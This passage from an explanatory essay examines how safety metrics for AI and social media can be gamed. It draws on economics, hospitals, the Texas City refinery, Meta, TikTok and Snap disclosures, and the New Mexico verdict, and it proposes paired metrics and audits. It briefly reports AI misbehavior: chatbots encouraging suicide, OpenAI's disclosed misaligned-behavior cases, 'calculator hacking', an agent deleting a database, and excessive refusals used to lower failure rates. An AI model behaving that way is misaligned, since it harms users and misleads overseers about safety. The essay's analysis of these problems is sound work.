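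In California, the company would have to report the death only if it resulted from one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Few people would call a chatbot's encouragement of suicide a loss of control in the sense that SB 53 seems to intend. If the chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations over a year, the company still might not have to report them. The total would exceed 50, but the deaths would probably not count as a single incident.

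## How the choice of metric changes what AI companies do

A company that knows which number a regulator, a court or the press will judge it by can often improve that number without making its product safer. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, now called Goodhart's law, its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

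Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained one way this happens in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a higher reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. In the simplest version, with one measured task, one unmeasured task and a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for each unit of measured work is:

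b = v₁ − s × v₂

Here v₁ is the value of a unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a safety team can either remove violating posts, which its managers count, or look for new kinds of failure, which nobody counts. If each removal is worth 10 and displaces half a unit of searching, and a full unit of searching is worth 20, the best reward for a removal is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, so the managers would do better to pay a flat salary. This assumes that people do some unmeasured work without being rewarded for it, as engineers who care about safety probably do.

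### What each metric rewards

A company looks worse on an incident count if it finds its own failures, publishes them or has many users. Suppose two chatbots each harm 100 people in a year. One developer searches its logs, finds 60 of the cases and publishes them all. The other waits for complaints and learns of 10. The first developer's count is six times as high for the same amount of harm. That developer could lower its count by closing the team that searches the logs, but undetected faults might then hurt more people.

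Violation prevalence doesn't penalize size, but a company can lower it by adding harmless traffic. If a chatbot fails in 100 of 1 million messages, its rate is 10 per 100,000. If the company then builds the chatbot into a calendar app and gains another million messages about meeting times, with no failures, the rate falls to 5 per 100,000 even though users still get the same 100 bad answers. The company may not intend this, since adding a chatbot to a calendar is an ordinary business decision.

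Narrowing the rules can produce the same fall. If 50 of the 100 failures were extreme diet tips and the company decided to allow them, the original rate would halve with no change in what the chatbot wrote.

A company can also lower the rate by refusing too much. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages are about medicines, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 100 of them. Refusing all 10,000 would eliminate those failures but also withhold 9,900 acceptable answers. Some of the users refused would turn to a worse source, and the chatbot's failure rate would not include any harm that resulted.

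If a company measures time-to-mitigation from detection, it can improve its score by detecting faults later. Suppose engineers who monitor a chatbot closely notice a fault on day 2 and need three days to find the cause and fix it. Engineers who wait for complaints might notice it on day 30, when the cause is obvious, and fix it in one day. The second team looks three times as fast, but its users had the fault for 31 days instead of 5. English hospitals did something similar under a target to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target.

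Measuring how many views posts received before removal can discourage platforms from removing them. If a platform reports the average number of views on posts it removed, a banned video with 5 million views will raise the average only if the platform takes it down.

Severity weights give companies an incentive to classify harms as less severe. With the weights that Abraham and colleagues used, reclassifying one incident from severe (weight 50) to substantial (10) would lower a company's total as much as preventing 40 negligible incidents. Reclassifying takes only a short argument about definitions, and it lowers the total most when applied to the worst harms.

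### More reports from better hospitals

Hospitals have relied on staff reports of errors for decades. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. The number detected per 1,000 patient-days differed about tenfold between units. Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more detected errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and found that staff in the high-error units discussed mistakes more openly. Eight units are too few to settle the question, but the finding suggested that fear of blame kept counts low in the other units.

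Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting*, using 18 months of reports from acute hospitals in England. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in staff surveys and on risk management ratings. But reporting rates had no apparent link to death rates, so the study supports reading a high count as a sign of openness more than of patient safety.

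In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion from almost 5.9 million English incident reports. About 70% of the incidents caused no harm. Hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims per bed, but they did not have lower mortality or more satisfied patients. Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said the hospital kept reports confidential and told them what it had learned, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.26. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reporting between hospitals. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety.

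The hospital evidence applies most directly to incidents that AI companies report themselves, such as OpenAI's disclosures of misaligned behavior or reports under the EU's AI Act. A regulator that receives 40 reports from one AI company and none from a similar one should probably investigate the second company first. The evidence applies less to the AI Incident Database, because a developer's openness has little effect on whether a journalist hears about a wrongful arrest.

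### A good injury rate at Texas City

Rates can mislead too. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. In 2004, the refinery's recordable injury rate had been the lowest in its history and about a third of the US refinery average, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report (2007).

The injury rate was an exposure-based measure, calculated correctly per hour worked. But it mostly reflected common accidents such as falls, cuts and strains, and the precautions that prevent falls do little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. The board found that managers had treated the injury rate as a sign of safety, and that relying on it had left them with a false picture of the risk of fires and explosions. The refinery's bonus plan used the same rate and included no measure of that risk, which is the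 situation Holmström and Milgrom's model describes. The record of past incidents did contain warnings, since flammable material had escaped from the same vent stack in eight earlier serious incidents.

The explosion shows that mild, common failures can become rarer while the risk of a disaster grows. Cost-cutting also contributed to it, and one accident can't show how often companies with good injury rates have serious hidden dangers. An AI company could make the same mistake by reducing rude replies and invented quotations, publishing the falling total, and treating it as evidence that its agents won't destroy a customer's data.

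### What platforms measured and what they published

Social media companies have published safety figures for years, and lawsuits have now revealed some of the figures they withheld. Two reports from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University, compare what the companies published with what they kept internal. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act with internal documents from US court cases. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) does the same for Snap and YouTube.

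The public assessments mostly listed safety features and counts of actions. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, Facebook removed 6.8 million pieces of content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and its own systems found 98.9% of them before anyone reported them. Chapman and Steinberg point out that readers can't tell whether 6.8 million is a lot or a little. The 98.9% doesn't help readers judge this, because it leaves out everything Facebook missed.

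The companies had much more informative figures internally. According to a Meta presentation, bullying, suicide and self-injury content, and violence and incitement were more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. An overall prevalence figure doesn't show that gap. According to the plaintiffs, Meta also allowed changes to its ranking algorithms to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general.

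TikTok is the clearest example of a measured goal limiting an unmeasured one. Its leaders approved tools to help people spend less time on the app, provided the tools cut usage by no more than 5%. The heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent at least 242 minutes a day on TikTok, so a 5% cut would reduce use by about 12 minutes a day for someone at the bottom of that group. TikTok tracked the lost minutes closely, and one employee warned that the tools could reduce advertising revenue. TikTok could still list the tools in its EU assessment as measures that reduce risk.

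Many of the features that companies listed had hardly any users. Between January 2024 and January 2025, about 1.5% of TikTok's users had turned on screen-time breaks. Before launching a break reminder for Instagram, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it, and only 0.4% turned it on. TikTok switched on its daily time-limit reminder by default, and 77% to 91% of its users had it. If regulators count safety features, a company gets the same credit for a feature that is on by default as for one that few people turn on.

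Snap seems to have built Family Center, its tool for parents, partly so that it could be counted. The initial goal, according to an internal message, was "to have a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to". According to court filings, 0.33% of Snapchat's teenage users were enrolled in it. Chapman and Steinberg also found that Snap had measured the prevalence of self-harm content for its EU assessment, the kind of evidence they want, but the figures were blacked out in the published version.

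Filings describe another Snap document in which product managers compared Snap's 50 deletions of underage accounts a day with TikTok's roughly 20 million a quarter, or about 220,000 a day. They thought publishing Snap's number would be "laughable". In December 2021, Snap had identified more than 43 million users as possibly under 13 and deleted 2,430 underage accounts. A rule requiring Snap to publish the count might have pushed it to delete more accounts. But it would also reward indiscriminate deletion, unless Snap had to publish how many of the deleted users were under 13.

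YouTube's documents suggest that a company may also avoid measuring whether its safeguards work. YouTube knew that autoplay had increased total watch time by 4%. But according to a discussion of its goals for 2025, staff didn't know whether its break and bedtime reminders worked and hadn't "looked too deeply".

Most of these documents became public through plaintiffs, who chose the ones that helped their case. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the companies had not yet had a full chance to respond. Many of the documents are several years old or concern only American users. They are strong evidence that the companies could measure more than they published, but weaker evidence of why they withheld the rest, because companies also keep figures private to protect trade secrets or because the measurements are rough.

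### Meta's precision figures

Meta began publishing its enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. For the first half of 2026, Meta reported averages of about 91% and 92%, respectively.

Reporting precision alongside prevalence exposes one kind of gaming. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, 91 of them correct, and then lowers its prevalence by removing another 50 posts that its software flags as merely suspicious. If half of those break the rules, precision falls from 91% to 77%. A platform that published only prevalence could present the change as a success.

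Even together, the two measures miss some problems. A platform can improve both by loosening its rules, because newly permitted posts no longer count as violations or require difficult decisions. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, but its precision figures start later that year, so they can't show the effect of the change. Overall precision can also hide poor decisions in one category. If a platform made 9 million spam removals that were 95% correct and 1 million hate speech removals that were 70% correct, its overall precision would be 92.5%.

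Meta itself decides which removals were correct, and it introduced its error rate while promoting a policy of making fewer mistakes. It also chose a flattering denominator for one version of the result, reporting that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in the quarter. At that rate, there could have been nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces. Still, publishing an error rate lets critics hold Meta accountable, and Meta could make the rate more informative by having outsiders recheck a sample of removals.

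### The New Mexico verdict

In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law. Lee reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children in 1st wave* (2026) that the jurors considered whether specific safety statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri and Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had misled users. They also had a checklist of facts that Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teenage suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026), Meta's lawyer had argued that the company repeatedly warned people that harmful content gets past its safeguards.

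Arturo Béjar testified to the jury about the reports in which Meta published its prevalence figures. But neither Lee's account nor the later judgment lists those figures among the statements the jury found misleading, so the verdict is not a finding that the figures were false.

The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, did rule on the reports after a second trial, held without a jury. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found them "insufficient" to disclose the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations, partly because they were hard to find, with no direct link from the company's home page. He also relied on testimony from an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, that the reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. Lubin's criticism fits Meta's removal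 counts better than its prevalence estimates, which come from samples of views. But those estimates don't show users how often teenagers have harmful experiences.

The jury based Meta's penalty on the total number of violations. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. Under this method, a company that misleads twice as many teenagers pays twice as much, however low its violation rate. The judge added $567 million for prevention and treatment, bringing the total to $942 million (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). Meta told CBS News that it would appeal the jury's verdict (*New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law over child exploitation*).

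The judge's order also created new metrics, some of which would be easy to game. Meta must have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation involving New Mexico users within 48 hours, but the 48 hours start only when someone submits a report. Meta must also improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse images by at least 5% over five years, from a baseline that it measures itself. The order doesn't define the rate or specify whether 5% means percentage points. To calculate the share of these images it detects, Meta would need to estimate how many it misses, and a low first estimate of that share would make the target easier to reach.

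Another part of the order addresses the incentive to send many reports regardless of their quality. A commander in the state's internet crimes unit testified that most of Meta's reports of child exploitation were "junk tips". About 75% required a warrant before officers could open them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed the contents. Sending a useless report takes a platform almost no effort, and Meta had presented its more than 2 million reports in the third quarter of 2025 as evidence of its work to protect children. The judge ordered human review of reports about new abuse images involving New Mexico users. If that works, the number of reports may fall as their quality rises, which Snap says happened with its own reports.

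The verdict punished a gap between public statements and internal knowledge, so it could make companies more willing to publish what they know. But because plaintiffs used internal studies as evidence, it could also make companies less willing to do such studies. Snap's record suggests that ignorance offers limited protection. Its head of user research testified that her team had never studied addiction or anxiety among users, yet Snap still faces hundreds of lawsuits. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) describes a later case in which a group of states also alleged that Meta lied about the risks.

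### What publishing has done for OpenAI

Among AI companies, OpenAI has published some of the most detailed failure rates, so it has the most to gain or lose from them. The harm to OpenAI that can be traced to publication is mostly bad publicity. When it published its figure on suicidal planning, journalists converted it into more than a million people a week, and the AI Incident Database added an entry that helped inflate one estimate of harm. A developer that had never looked for such conversations would have avoided both.

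Publication also brought some benefits. Because OpenAI had released figures on its models' responses, Mengesha and colleagues could estimate that chatbots' failure rate in these conversations had fallen. Without them, outsiders would have seen only a rising number of incidents. Readers could also see from OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 that its simulation had predicted some failures well and missed others badly, which makes the successful forecasts more believable.

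None of this shows that publishing changed how many people used ChatGPT, what OpenAI earned or how regulators treated it. Pressure that existed before publication can also be mistaken for a result of it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, two months before the company released its figures on suicidal planning.

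CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating possible violations by both companies. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed its 13 cases of misaligned behavior in September and October, so those disclosures can't have started it. Axios reported later in October, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

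If the FTC compares companies' public claims with the internal records it demands, companies will have good reason to publish accurate rates and stop making vague promises of safety. But the demands could also discourage companies from keeping detailed incident logs, because those that do have more documents to hand over. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the FTC treats a thorough log as a sign of care or as a list of offenses, which the investigation hasn't yet shown.

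There is no direct evidence that any safety metric has changed an AI company's behavior. Nobody appears to have compared AI companies before and after they began publishing failure rates, or checked whether those that publish fix problems sooner than those that don't. OpenAI's example doesn't settle the question, because the company was changing its models, facing lawsuits and responding to new laws at the same time. The predictions here rest on economic theory and on evidence from hospitals, refineries and social media platforms. The platforms are the closest comparison, since they also control their own logs and write their own rules, but the evidence shows what they chose to measure and publish more clearly than how a different metric would have changed their behavior.

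### Paired metrics and fixed definitions

One remedy is to publish a second figure that would get worse if a company gamed the first.

| Metric | Figure to publish beside it | What the second figure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Number of conversations searched, and the share of incidents the company found itself | A low count that comes from not looking |
| Violation prevalence | Total failures, and the rate for each type of use | Harmless traffic that dilutes the rate |
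| Violation prevalence | Share of acceptable requests refused | Excessive refusals |
| Time from detection to fix | Time from first occurrence to fix | Slow detection |
| Reach of removed content | Reach of violating content still online | Widely seen posts that the company left up |
| Severity-weighted total | Number of failures at each level, with examples | Harms moved to a lower level |

Pairing a failure rate with a second figure works best when the second figure is hard to manipulate in the same way. The total number of failures is a good second figure when harmless traffic dilutes the rate, because a million messages about meeting times lower the rate but not the total. The time of first occurrence is less reliable, because the company usually has to reconstruct it from its own logs. The oil industry adopted a form of pairing after the Texas City refinery explosion. In 2010, the American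 Petroleum Institute published a standard set of process-safety indicators, including leaks and demands on safety equipment, for companies to track alongside worker injuries.

Adding metrics can't completely solve the problem, because some important work will always be hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests lowering the stakes attached to any single metric in that case. For example, a regulator could use a failure rate to decide where to investigate but not to set fines, and a company could leave the rate out of its formula for executives' bonuses.

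Fixed definitions make it harder to improve a rate by changing the rules. Meta attributed rises in prevalence in two consecutive quarters of 2025 largely to changes in how its reviewers labeled posts. Relabeling an old sample could have tested that explanation. But definitions written for an old product can miss failures in a new one, as when a rule about harmful text doesn't cover an agent that deletes a database. Companies could start a series with new definitions and continue the old one for a few years, which costs more but preserves the comparison.

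### Forecasts, audits and protection for people who report

A company that registers a forecast before release, as OpenAI did with its deployment simulations, can't choose which categories to publish after seeing the results. Registration also exposes large errors, such as the 21-fold one for calculator hacking. But if a company gets credit whenever the real rate is below its prediction, it will predict high rates. Judging the forecast by the size of its error in either direction removes that incentive. An accurate forecast doesn't make a high failure rate acceptable, so the company also needs to set a limit on the failure rate in advance.

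Outside audits have the strongest experimental support of these remedies, though from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. The researchers randomly selected half of the factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

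Judge Biedscheid made a similar comparison when he refused New Mexico's request for an outside monitor at Meta. He said a monitor at a polluting factory would usually measure the pollution and report whether it was within satisfactory levels, but the state wanted one who would also choose the pollutants and set the levels. An auditor of failure rates could avoid this objection by testing a company's figures against definitions that someone else had already set. The main obstacles are access and privacy. Barnett reviewed YouTube's method without access to its data or code, and an auditor of a chatbot might have to read people's private conversations. Meta must at least keep its research library open, and the New Mexico First Judicial District Court let university oversight boards, not Meta, decide which researchers qualify.

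Audits can check the failures that a company records, but employees are often the first to know about the ones it doesn't. Many failures can stay hidden if employees don't report them. According to Peter Nørbjerg, who worked in Danish air traffic control, reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 after a 2001 law let controllers report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. The increase presumably came from more reporting, not more dangerous flying. If an AI company gave its engineers the same protection, its incident count would probably rise too, and a regulator would have to be ready to treat the first increase as good news.
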